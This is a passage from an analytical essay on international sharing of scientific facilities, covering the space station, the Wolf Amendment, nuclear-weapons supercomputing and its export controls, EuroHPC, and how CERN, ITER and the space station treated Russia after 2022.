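The arrangement is hard to extend to new members because the original partners divided up the station's space, power and crew time among themselves. Admitting Russia meant renegotiating everything, which took about as long as the first negotiation.

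### China outside

China put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003. Four years later a Chinese vice-minister of science said his country hoped to join the station, but no invitation came. In April 2011 Congress made cooperation much harder by including the Wolf Amendment, written by the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, in a spending law. The amendment, as quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed the restriction ever since.

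Wolf argued that China would take American technology and had little to offer in return. He also objected on moral grounds to working with a government that persecuted its own citizens.

The Wolf Amendment allows more cooperation with China than is often assumed. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* advises staff that projects that also involve other countries are generally permitted. Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that NASA can also hold bilateral talks if it notifies Congress at least 30 days in advance that the talks will not harm national security or economic interests. But the amendment discouraged even harmless work. Kulacki (2013), in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*, reports that a joint project dating from 1997 to measure the Earth's shape and gravity stopped after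 the amendment passed and resumed only in 2013.

China's own station, Tiangong, received its first crew on 17 June 2021, and the last of its three modules arrived in 2022. It has roughly a fifth of the mass of the International Space Station. China's leaders approved a programme that was to end with a space station in 1992, before even Russia had joined the American project, and a small test station reached orbit five months after the Wolf Amendment passed. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes China's decision to build alone almost entirely to American efforts to shut it out, but the Wolf Amendment, at least, came too late to explain that decision. Exclusion may still have removed an alternative.

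Exclusion may not have slowed China for long, if at all. An article in The Space Review argues that China's programme advanced rapidly while American exploration slowed, and that continued isolation will push the two countries to develop separate technologies. China could also get know-how from outside the United States. In the mid-1990s it bought spacecraft technology and astronaut training from Russia, which had just become America's partner.

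China began permanently occupying a space station in 2022, more than 21 years after permanent occupation of the International Space Station (ISS) began. As a member of the ISS partnership, China could have learned much earlier how to keep crews alive and equipment running for years at a time. It would also have spent less on its own station, or gone without one. But China started late and was in no hurry, so most of the 21-year gap cannot be attributed to its exclusion.

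Exclusion probably made China's space programme somewhat slower and more expensive without denying China any capability it badly wanted. It also left the United States without a close view of the Chinese programme or any say in its standards. When a Chinese crew got into difficulty in orbit and people online called for SpaceX to rescue it, The Space Review pointed out that American and Chinese capsules use different docking mechanisms.

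Clean interfaces could have limited what China learned, as they did with Russia, so the station's design does not explain the different treatment. The two countries' positions explain more. Russia in 1993 was weak and declining, had hardware that the United States needed, and might export missile know-how if left alone. China after 2003 was a rising power with little that the station lacked and much to learn from it. In Grieco's terms, the gap in gains would have favoured China, and the United States had more reason to care about that gap than it had with Russia. Timing also mattered, because Russia joined while the station was still being designed and China asked to join after the partners had already divided it up.

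### What comes after the station

The partnership with Russia has survived the war in Ukraine, but the station is wearing out. Russia's Zvezda module has leaked air since 2019. In June 2026 NASA astronauts briefly took shelter as the leaks worsened, which complicated plans by NASA and Congress to keep the station operating until at least 2032, according to Turner (2026), in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*.

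The station's retirement date remains unsettled. In July 2026 the office of Russia's first deputy prime minister announced a joint plan with the United States to end operations at the end of 2030 (郝, *俄美制定联合计划 国际空间站运行拟于2030年底结束*, 2026). In November a NASA spokesman told the Russian news agency TASS that NASA saw no difficulty in operating the station beyond 2030 (Lenta.ru, *НАСА заявило об отсутствии трудностей для эксплуатации МКС после 2030 года*, 2026). When the station is retired, a SpaceX vehicle is to push it into the Pacific under a June 2024 contract (Space Daily, *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million*, 2026).

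No government has proposed a successor on the same terms. The United States plans to replace the station with a privately owned one, though Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay* reports that the companies competing for NASA funding complain of uncertain schedules and budgets. Russia plans a national station, and China already has one. Europe, Japan and Canada, which now partly own and help run a station, would become customers on a station owned by someone else. Russia was worth admitting in 1993 partly because the United States could barely pay for a station, and that reason for sharing would disappear if private companies made stations cheap enough.

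## Keeping the machines national: classified supercomputing

A rich state can afford a supercomputer without a partner. El Capitan, the machine on which the United States simulates its nuclear weapons, cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). A partner paying half would save Washington $300 million. Under Grieco's formula, a leader with k = 2 would accept that deal only if the spillover were worth less than $150 million, and help with designing warheads is surely worth more. No nuclear power is known to have pooled such a machine with another state.

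### What the machines calculate

Electronic computers have been used for codebreaking and weapons work from the start. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the first two, Britain's Colossus and the American ENIAC, to the Allied war effort. Colossus helped to decipher German messages. The US Army commissioned ENIAC to compute artillery tables, but its first large job, at the end of 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

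A weapons code divides a model of the warhead into small cells. For each cell, the computer stores quantities such as density, temperature and velocity, calculates how they change over a tiny fraction of a microsecond, and repeats this until the simulated explosion is over. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but need more computation. Halving their width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes about 16 times as much work.

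Signals-intelligence agencies use computers to sort intercepted messages, look for statistical patterns and try possible keys. In 1962 IBM delivered a codebreaking machine called Harvest to the US National Security Agency. IBM had built Harvest around Stretch, a computer it supplied to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1961. Codebreakers have an extra reason for secrecy, because a target that learns someone is reading its cipher will change it. Britain kept Colossus secret for about thirty years. A partner who could see a codebreaking machine's work would learn which ciphers its owner could read, possibly including the partner's own.

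### After the last test

During the Cold War, American weapons designers could use fairly simple simulations because they checked the results with underground tests. Testing ended with a shot called Divider in September 1992, according to Sandia Lab News. The laboratories then had to vouch for warheads that they could no longer test and that would stay in service long past their planned lifetimes.

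The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), a history of the simulation programme, gives plutonium as an example of the problem. The metal decays slowly and forms tiny helium bubbles inside itself, and by 2030 several types of American weapon will contain plutonium parts more than 50 years old. Ageing also forces designers to simulate in three dimensions. Two are enough for a perfectly round object, but not for one with a crack on one side. A grid with 1,000 cells along each edge has a million cells in two dimensions and a billion in three.

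In 1995 the department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) under Vic Reis, who ran its weapons programmes, and Gil Weigand of the Sandia laboratory. They aimed to increase computing power about 10,000-fold in roughly ten years, to 100 teraflops (100 trillion calculations per second). The laboratories had worked out that they would need this much to begin moving to three-dimensional simulations.

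The supercomputer industry was poorly equipped to help because governments had cut their orders after the Cold War and several makers had gone bankrupt. ASCI therefore paid companies to link thousands of ordinary commercial processors, which were slower than specialized ones but improving faster, and this method worked.

| Year | Machine | Laboratory | Speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | ASCI Red | Sandia | 1 |
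| 2005 | ASCI Purple | Livermore | 100 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 1,000 |
| 2024 | El Capitan | Livermore | 1,809,000 |

The laboratories check their codes against records of old nuclear tests and against new non-nuclear experiments. Such codes helped them merge most versions of the B61 bomb into a single model, the B61-12, without a nuclear test. The laboratories first used simulation to keep old warheads in service and now also use it to design new ones. El Capitan's tasks include work on two warheads still under development, the W87-1 and the W93, according to the Livermore laboratory (LLNL, 2024).

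In the autumn of 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy constantly tests them in non-explosive ways. The United States had not resumed explosive testing by late 2026, so its laboratories still depended on simulation.

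### Weather and warheads

A weather model, like a weapons code, divides its subject into cells and moves them forward in small time steps. The two can run on the same processors, and nobody outside the building can tell which one a computer is running. Militaries and civilians also both use computers widely, which puts them in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone for arms control.

The United States has tried inspecting computers it sold abroad. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, found these visits of limited value because inspectors could confirm where a machine was but not how its owner used it. To learn that, they would have to read the owner's programs and data, which a weather service might allow but an oil company or an army would not.

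A fast computer gives only limited help to a state trying to build its first nuclear weapon. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulating a nuclear explosion depends on codes and data that come partly from real tests, and few countries have such data. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Supercomputers matter more for later generations of weapons, such as warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. They are therefore most useful to a state that has already tested, which can use them to run fewer tests and hide its progress.

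The United States follows the same logic at home, keeping its weapons codes and test data secret but being fairly open about the hardware and the mathematics. The Department of Energy lets academic and industrial researchers use computers "of the same caliber" as those at the weapons laboratories. El Capitan shares a data centre with Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design for unclassified work. In 1997 the department also began paying five universities to develop large simulation codes as academic counterparts to the weapons codes.

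Whoever owns the supercomputers decides who may log on to each one. A government that sells a computer abroad gives up that control, so Washington tried to limit which computers foreigners could buy.

### Two suppliers and an Indian weather centre

In the 1980s nearly all supercomputers came from the United States and Japan. The two governments agreed on common export controls, because a refusal by one would have achieved little if the other's companies made the sale.

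Under the terms that White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater described in 1991, a supercomputer was any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Sales to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, including those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, required strict safeguards against misuse, and the two governments would consult before each sale. They also hoped to bring in European countries where companies were starting to make supercomputers.

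India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the mid-1980s its scientists asked to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24, to forecast the monsoon. Washington refused to sell that model and in 1987 approved the X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two, for weather research only.

India bought the weaker Cray and also decided to build its own machines. In 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which presented the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine linked 64 transputers, British chips designed to work in parallel. Because India could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, it bought many slower ones and connected them, much as ASCI would do a few years later. The centre later installed a PARAM in Moscow.

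The refusal probably held back Indian weather forecasting, since parallel machines were then hard to program and the weather centre relied on its Cray for years. The effect of the refusal on Indian weapons is less clear. India had data from only one nuclear test, so even the better Cray could not have simulated new designs with much confidence, and India tested again in 1998.

### Thresholds that the hardware overtook

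A numerical threshold is easy for customs officers to apply, but computers kept getting faster, so the United States kept raising its limits. In 1993 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. From 1996 companies needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 to civilian buyers, in a group of countries that included Russia, China and India. By 2002 the limit for these countries was 190,000.

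McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for export licensing. Had Washington kept that threshold, most of them would have needed export licenses.

Buyers could also stay below any threshold by importing many small computers and linking them. The American weapons programme had helped make this easier. ASCI and its successor gave early funding to InfiniBand, now the most common way to connect the processors in a supercomputer, and to Lustre, the file system most large computing centres use.

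Russia bought American supercomputers for its weapons laboratories, as its atomic energy minister announced in January 1997. It had ample test data and, like the United States, had stopped testing, so it was among the countries that would gain most from faster computers. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export laws and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed, according to GAO.

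American manufacturers argued that strict export limits only sent customers to foreign competitors. The evidence for this was weak in 1998, when subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market. Two of their three main Japanese rivals told GAO they had sold nothing to countries such as Russia and China. Japan, Germany and Britain also had similar controls. Small computers that buyers could link together were harder to control than large ones from Japan.

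The government defended the higher limits by arguing that the machines were already too widely available to control. GAO complained that officials had never clearly stated which security interests the controls protected, or how countries of concern could benefit from a computer of a given speed. Without that information, nobody could tell whether a new limit was too high or realistic.

### Intel chips and Chinese chips

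In 2013 Tianhe-2, a Chinese military university's machine with Intel processors, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers. Operators enter their machines voluntarily and run a standard test.

In February 2015 the Commerce Department blocked exports to four Chinese facilities linked to Tianhe-2, saying it believed their computers were helping with nuclear weapons work. Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade, so the university designed its own, which were ready about two years after the upgrade had been due. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) still cites the block as a grievance.

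Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in June 2016. It used only Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Work on its processors began before the American ban, although many people saw the machine as China's response to it. An earlier chip from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, and the sixteen months between the ban and the June 2016 ranking were too short to design and build such a machine. The ban may have brought the Chinese designers more money and customers.

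### A supercomputer in cubic feet

The 2015 controls named particular facilities. In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued much broader controls that also covered whole categories of equipment and use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and chip-making equipment. It also required licences for other goods going into a supercomputer in China, and it applied to some products made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by citing the use of supercomputers for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses.

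A supercomputer now meant a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less, according to the definition quoted in BakerHostetler's *Expanded export controls on doing business with China*. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops. The maximum volume is about that of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. Without this limit, a company's scattered computers might together count as one supercomputer.

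The 100-petaflop threshold applies to double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits and is normally used to simulate physics. For single precision, which keeps about half as many digits, the threshold is 200 petaflops. AI training mostly uses even less precise numbers, but the chips that do it can usually handle single and double precision too. About 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, reach the double-precision threshold on paper. The definition therefore covers a modest AI data centre as well as a weapons laboratory's computer such as El Capitan, which has about 28 times the threshold capacity. As with MTOPS, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary machines every year.

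### Out of the rankings and back

China responded to the growing controls partly by publishing less about its supercomputers. In late 2019 it had more than 200 machines on the TOP500 list. In 2021 specialists reported that China was running two exascale computers, capable of at least a million trillion calculations per second, but neither appeared in the ranking. China stopped submitting new machines in 2023, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

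Fear of further restrictions is the most plausible reason. An entry in the ranking identifies a machine's site and processors, which helps officials decide whose supplies to cut off. In April 2021 the Commerce Department had added seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations to its blacklist, including the national centre in Shenzhen. Whatever the reason, Washington now had less information about the effects of its controls.

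The Shenzhen centre ended China's absence in June 2026 with LineShine, which entered the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500 (2026) lists its speed as 2.198 exaflops, more than 20 percent ahead of El Capitan. Its 304-core processors, internal network and operating system are Chinese. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it stayed first in November, but that China had only 18 machines on the list, against 163 for the United States. China appears to be choosing which of its supercomputers to disclose.

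Xinhua's commentary presents LineShine as proof that the controls failed and even helped China. A state news agency can be expected to say this, but Jack Dongarra, who helps organize the TOP500, also thinks export controls may have spurred China to invest in its own hardware, according to TechCentral.ie's *China reclaims top spot in supercomputer rankings with LineShine system*. Experts who spoke to Reuters were less impressed. LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because China still cannot buy the tools to make them, and it came only fourth in a test that more closely resembles AI work.

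These judgements concern different kinds of computing. The main TOP500 test uses double-precision arithmetic, as most weapons simulations do, and China has caught up in that kind of computing. LineShine performs about 52 billion calculations per second per watt, against El Capitan's 61 billion, so it needs somewhat more electricity for the same work, but the difference would matter little to a weapons laboratory. In AI hardware, the controls may still be holding China back.

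The ranking is also a poor guide to who has the most computing power. Its first five machines are the only publicly verified exascale computers, according to the Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026), but most large cloud companies don't enter. A 2025 study cited by Reuters found that a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Governments once owned the largest computers and could decide who used them, but much of the capacity now belongs to companies that sell it.

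### Europe's shared machines

European states do share supercomputers. In 2018 the European Union and a group of European governments set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to buy machines that few of them would have bought alone. Its fastest, JUPITER, is at Jülich in Germany and ranks fifth in the world, with a speed of exactly 1 exaflop. It cost about €500 million, of which EuroHPC paid half and Germany the rest. Another EuroHPC machine, LUMI, is in northern Finland, and about ten countries split the part of its cost that EuroHPC did not pay.

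The Union receives computing time in proportion to what it paid, up to half of the total, and the states that paid the rest distribute their own share. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for the Union's time if they are based in a member state or in a country associated with the relevant EU programmes. An institute in China or the United States therefore cannot apply in its own right. Reviewers choose among the scientific proposals. The machines are for civilian work, mainly research, and commercial users can have no more than a fifth of the Union's time.

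CERN's founders only had to exclude a reactor, whereas EuroHPC has to prevent military use of its computers. It does this by reviewing applications and controlling accounts. This is easier than inspecting an exported computer, because the operator runs the machine and can cut off a user. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, runs its warhead simulations on separate computers belonging to the military division of its atomic energy commission. EuroHPC chose the same commission to operate its second exascale machine, on a site near Paris next to one of the division's centres.

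Sharing was also easier because no member had a lead to protect. JUPITER's main processors come from the American company Nvidia, so EuroHPC's members could pool money and computing time without revealing much secret know-how to one another. But they depend on a supplier whose government is not a member and has already restricted chip sales to other countries. EuroHPC funds work on European processors partly to reduce this dependence. Reducing it also matters for European plans to develop AI jointly.

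### AI in the weapons laboratories

American weapons laboratories now use their computers for AI as well as simulation. Livermore's plans for El Capitan include AI assistants trained on classified data. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the laboratory has to guard an assistant's weights as closely as the documents it was trained on. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories.

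The largest American programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes a single system combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI, and says the system's purpose is American technological leadership.

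Several federal agencies were contributing to the Genesis Mission, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). In July, the Department of Energy announced nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The first-year count reached 297 in October (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

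Genesis could make American computing harder to share. Foreign scientists can already apply for time on the open machines at the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories, because the department runs its weapons codes elsewhere. Connecting the laboratories' data and models would make that separation harder to maintain, since a model trained on many unclassified sources might produce information that the department considers secret. The department could still give foreigners a version without the sensitive data, but it would first have to decide which data become sensitive when combined.

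## What happened to shared facilities after Russia invaded Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it was taking part in CERN, ITER and the International Space Station. It has since lost its place at CERN but remains in ITER and the space station. Many of the same governments were involved in all three. Most of CERN's members belong to the European Union, which hosts ITER and pays the largest share of its cost, and several also help run the station. Different attitudes to the war therefore cannot explain much of the difference in outcomes.

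### CERN lets an agreement expire

Russia was an observer at CERN's governing Council but never a member, and its institutes worked on experiments under a five-year cooperation agreement. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The CERN Council (2022) also halted joint events and stopped granting contracts of association to newcomers from Russian and Belarusian institutions, though people who already had contracts could continue.

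In June 2022 CERN's Council declared that it intended to end CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, but would keep watching events in Ukraine (CERN Courier, *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*, 2022). Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, described this as "leaving the door ajar" (Research Professional News, *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*).

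The agreements renewed automatically unless one side gave written notice at least six months before they expired. The Belarusian agreement ran until 27 June 2024, so CERN had to give notice by late December 2023. The Council took its final vote on 15 December, less than two weeks before that deadline. Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced after the vote. The experiment teams had 29 months after the first declaration to reassign their Russian colleagues' work.

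In September 2024 a CERN spokesman said that cutting ties with Russia would affect "less than 500" scientists, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 15 Belarusians had reportedly lost access already. The Russian group made up at most about 4 percent of CERN's more than 12,000 visiting researchers, but this count came two and a half years after the invasion and leaves out anyone who had already left or found a post elsewhere. The cutoff depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist at a German university could stay.

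CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, which the socialist states had founded in 1956. In March 2022 the CERN Council (2022) suspended the institute's observer status, withdrew CERN scientists from its committees and ruled out new collaborations. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, those measures remain in force, but the institute still takes part in CERN's activities. CERN therefore lets physicists employed at Dubna work on its experiments but excludes those employed by Russian institutes in Moscow, about 120 kilometres away.

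Russia hosts the institute in Dubna and pays most of its budget, but the institute is legally an international organization with other member states. That is probably why CERN treated it differently. CERN still had a choice, since the Council considered ending this agreement too and decided against it.

CERN also broke with Russia without sanctions forcing it to. Its notice presents the exclusion as a decision of the CERN Council. The United Nations has imposed no sanctions on Russia over the war, and Russia could veto any in the Security Council, although Hof and colleagues write that the exclusion followed UN sanctions.

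### ITER keeps its Russian member

All seven ITER members, including Russia, attended the project's Council meeting in June 2026 and pledged their continued support, according to ITER (2026). By then the European Union had excluded Russian state institutions from various research programmes and banned Russian funding of European scientific bodies. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that Russia still has its share in ITER and that Russian engineers work at the French site. In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked how ITER could end its dependence on Russia. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state can leave the project only by its own choice.

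Jørgensen's answer fits the ITER treaty, which has no expulsion procedure. General treaty law still allows the other parties to suspend a state that commits a material breach, but only if they all agree, including China and India. Invading Ukraine also did not breach the ITER treaty.

The lack of an expulsion clause in the ITER treaty may have mattered a good deal. Its Council needs six votes for an ordinary decision during construction, and Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea together have exactly six. If the treaty had allowed expulsion by ordinary decision, the four could have removed Russia without the votes of China or India, though they might not have wanted to.

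If the other ITER members had expelled Russia, they would have had to replace Russian hardware. Russia's contributions include switchgear, busbars (the heavy conductors that carry current to the magnets), and resistors that absorb the magnets' energy in an emergency. It also made superconductor for the magnets, at a plant in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes a year. In November 2022, eight months into the war, a Russian ring magnet about nine metres across left St Petersburg for the site. Each delivery makes ITER less dependent on Russia, yet Russia's standing has not changed. This suggests that the treaty protects Russia's membership more than the parts do, though other members may also value Russian money and expertise.

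### The station keeps flying

Under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, Russia can withdraw on a year's notice, but the other partners have no procedure for expelling it. In July 2022 Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that Russia would leave after 2024, but it stayed.

On 14 July 2026 a Soyuz capsule took two Russians and the American astronaut Anil Menon to the International Space Station, where they joined three Americans, three Russians and a European. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, watched the launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. He was the first NASA chief to go there in eight years, according to *US-Russian crew arrives at the International Space Station for 8-month mission* (Isachenkov, 2026).

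A month earlier, the two agencies had disagreed about how to repair the air leaks in the Russian segment. That June, NASA ordered its astronauts to take shelter and prepare for evacuation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026).

In November NASA confirmed that Americans would keep flying on Soyuz and Russians on American capsules. A NASA spokesman said the exchange keeps people aboard who can do essential maintenance and spacewalks (Говорит Москва, *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*). If one country's capsules were grounded, someone trained on its half of the station would still be aboard. Russia launched another cargo ship to the station on 24 November (Wall, 2026, *Russia launches Progress cargo ship to the International Space Station*).

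The partners have extended their cooperation during the war. In August 2025 Roscosmos still expected joint operations to end in 2028, but the plan is now to stop at the end of 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). The current head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, said in October that the United States had asked for the later date and that the station would come down in 2031 or 2032. The same day, Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said the partners were discussing operations until 2032, according to РИА Новости's *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС* (2026).

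Longer joint operations have not led to new joint projects. Manturov said Russia would still begin deploying its own station in 2028, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题*, 2026). Isachenkov writes that plans for Russia to join Artemis, NASA's lunar programme, have collapsed, and that Roscosmos is working with China on a lunar mission instead. The closest thing to a new joint project is talks on technical standards that both countries could use on their separate future stations.

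### Law or dependence

| Russian participant | Legal position | How the others could remove it | Likely cost of a break | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian institutes at CERN | Five-year agreement, Russia an observer | Six months' notice before expiry | Lost money and expertise | Out since November 2024 |
| Dubna institute at CERN | Separate agreement, institute an observer | Decision of CERN's Council | Lost expertise | Existing work continues |
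| Russia in ITER | Full member | No procedure | Missing parts and delay | Full member |
| Russia in the space station | Full partner | No procedure | Possible loss of the station | Full partner, operations extended |

Russia kept its place in projects where it was a full member, the other members had no procedure for expelling it, and they relied on its hardware. All three conditions held at ITER and the International Space Station, and none held for the Russian institutes at CERN, so comparing these cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Full membership and protection from expulsion are hard to separate even in principle, because states that negotiate the first also negotiate the second.

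CERN's tie with the Dubna institute shows only that such a tie can survive without any of the three. CERN was free to end it and did not obviously need it, but kept it in a reduced form.

Two other European decisions help to separate the effect of law from that of dependence. In 2022 the European Space Agency had a Mars rover almost ready to launch on a Russian rocket, with a Russian platform to land it. The agency suspended the project in March and ended the cooperation in July, although this delayed the rover from 2022 to at least 2028. European utilities, by contrast, still buy Russian nuclear fuel. Harici reports that imports rose from 253 tonnes in the first four months of 2025 to 281 tonnes in the same months of 2026, and that the European Commission has delayed a planned ban. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, has about 44 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity.

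Europe depended on Russia for a Mars launch and for power station fuel, and no treaty prevented it from ending either arrangement. It gave up the launch, which meant a long delay, but not the fuel, which keeps power stations running. The choice seems to depend on how much damage a break would do and how soon.

By that standard, dependence alone would probably have saved the space station partnership. The station relies mainly on Russian engines to maintain its altitude, and Russian modules draw some of their power from American solar panels. The United States needs Russia less now that it has its own crew capsules, in use since 2020, and American cargo ships have shown that they can raise the orbit too. But a sudden break would still endanger the station and its crew. ITER is more like the Mars rover, because losing Russia would mean further delay and expense for a project that is already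 late and over budget. The lack of an expulsion procedure probably did more than dependence to keep Russia in ITER.

Exemptions from sanctions allowed governments to keep working with Russia but do little to explain why they wanted to. When the European Union tightened its export controls in February 2022, it let national authorities license dual-use goods for intergovernmental space programmes and for civil nuclear cooperation, including research. American rules also allowed licences for space cooperation between governments. Without such exemptions, shipments of parts could have stopped even if treaties allowed them. But the governments that wrote the exemptions were partners in the same projects and presumably meant to protect them.

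CERN's history supports the view that partners weigh what they would lose. Hof and colleagues note that its exchanges with Soviet laboratories survived the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. CERN's physicists then needed Serpukhov's record-breaking accelerator, whereas by 2022 the leading machine was in Geneva and Russian physicists needed access to it. The two cases also differ because Ukraine was an associate member of CERN when Russia invaded, so maintaining ties with Russia would have meant cooperating with a state at war with one of CERN's associates. Ukraine is not a member of ITER or the space station partnership.

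### Money for the next collider

All of these partnerships began when relations with Russia were better. CERN now needs a new commitment from governments, lasting decades. Its proposed Future Circular Collider would occupy a ring more than three times as long as the present 27-kilometre one and would cost about €16 billion. In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, appealed to European governments not to retreat from basic research, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). He said that the founders had set up CERN in the hard years after the Second World War, and that industry would benefit from work on superconductors.

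Feresin (2026) writes in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the scientific case for the project is settled but its funding is not. Germany, the member that pays the most, has doubted that the project is affordable. WinFuture expects a final decision around 2028 and a start of operations in the late 2040s, so governments would be paying for about two decades before they saw any results.

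Outsiders have shown interest in CERN's proposed collider but have pledged little of its cost. In April 2024 the United States signed a statement that it intended to collaborate on the project if CERN's members approved it, but committed no money. Wang Yifang, who leads the planning of a rival Chinese machine, said in 2025 that China would seek to join the European one if CERN approved it first. Private donors pledged about €860 million in December 2025, roughly 5 percent of the cost.

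The dispute over CERN's proposed collider so far provides little evidence about whether hostile states can still start a project together, because the governments that would have to pay are mostly allies and their stated doubts are about cost. The war affects them mainly through their budgets, since European governments are raising defence spending while CERN is asking them to fund the collider.

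## Which conditions separate the shared cases from the withheld ones

Treaties and dependence help to explain why partners stay in a project, but before that a government has to decide to share. The histories of accelerators, fusion, the space station and supercomputers suggest five conditions that might make a leader willing:

1. Separability: partners can build a useful shared facility without the part that has military value.
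2. Distance from military use: a partner would need at least ten more years of research to turn what it learns into a military capability.
3. Cost: the leader wants the facility enough to pay a share of it, but not enough to pay for all of it.
4. Containment of know-how: partners can use the facility without learning how to reproduce its sensitive parts.
5. Political gain: the leader gets something from a partner's membership besides help with the facility, such as influence over that partner's policies.

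Partners can protect sensitive know-how by leaving the sensitive part out of a shared project (separability), as at CERN, or by including it but keeping its design from one another (containment), as on the space station.

The table scores nine decisions by what governments knew at the time, as far as the record allows. The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it to 15 or 20 years would not change any score.

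| Case | Separable | Far from military use | Leader wants to split the cost | Know-how contained | Political gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's accelerators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Shared |
| A reactor at CERN | No | No | No | No | No | Rejected |
| Joint fusion laboratory, 1958 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not built |
| ITER | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Shared |
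| Inertial fusion | Partly | No | No | No | No | Largely withheld |
| Space station with Russia | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Space station with China | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | China excluded |
| Weapons computing | No | No | No | No | No | Withheld |
| EuroHPC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Shared |

Several of these scores are debatable. Britain was the leader among CERN's members, but most of the political gain went to the United States, which never joined. The reactor gets a "No" on cost because Britain and France already had research reactors. The station with China also gets a "No" on cost because the existing partners had already divided the costs by the time China showed interest. EuroHPC had no leader in the strict sense, so its scores describe the members that paid the most.

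### How far cost explains the outcomes

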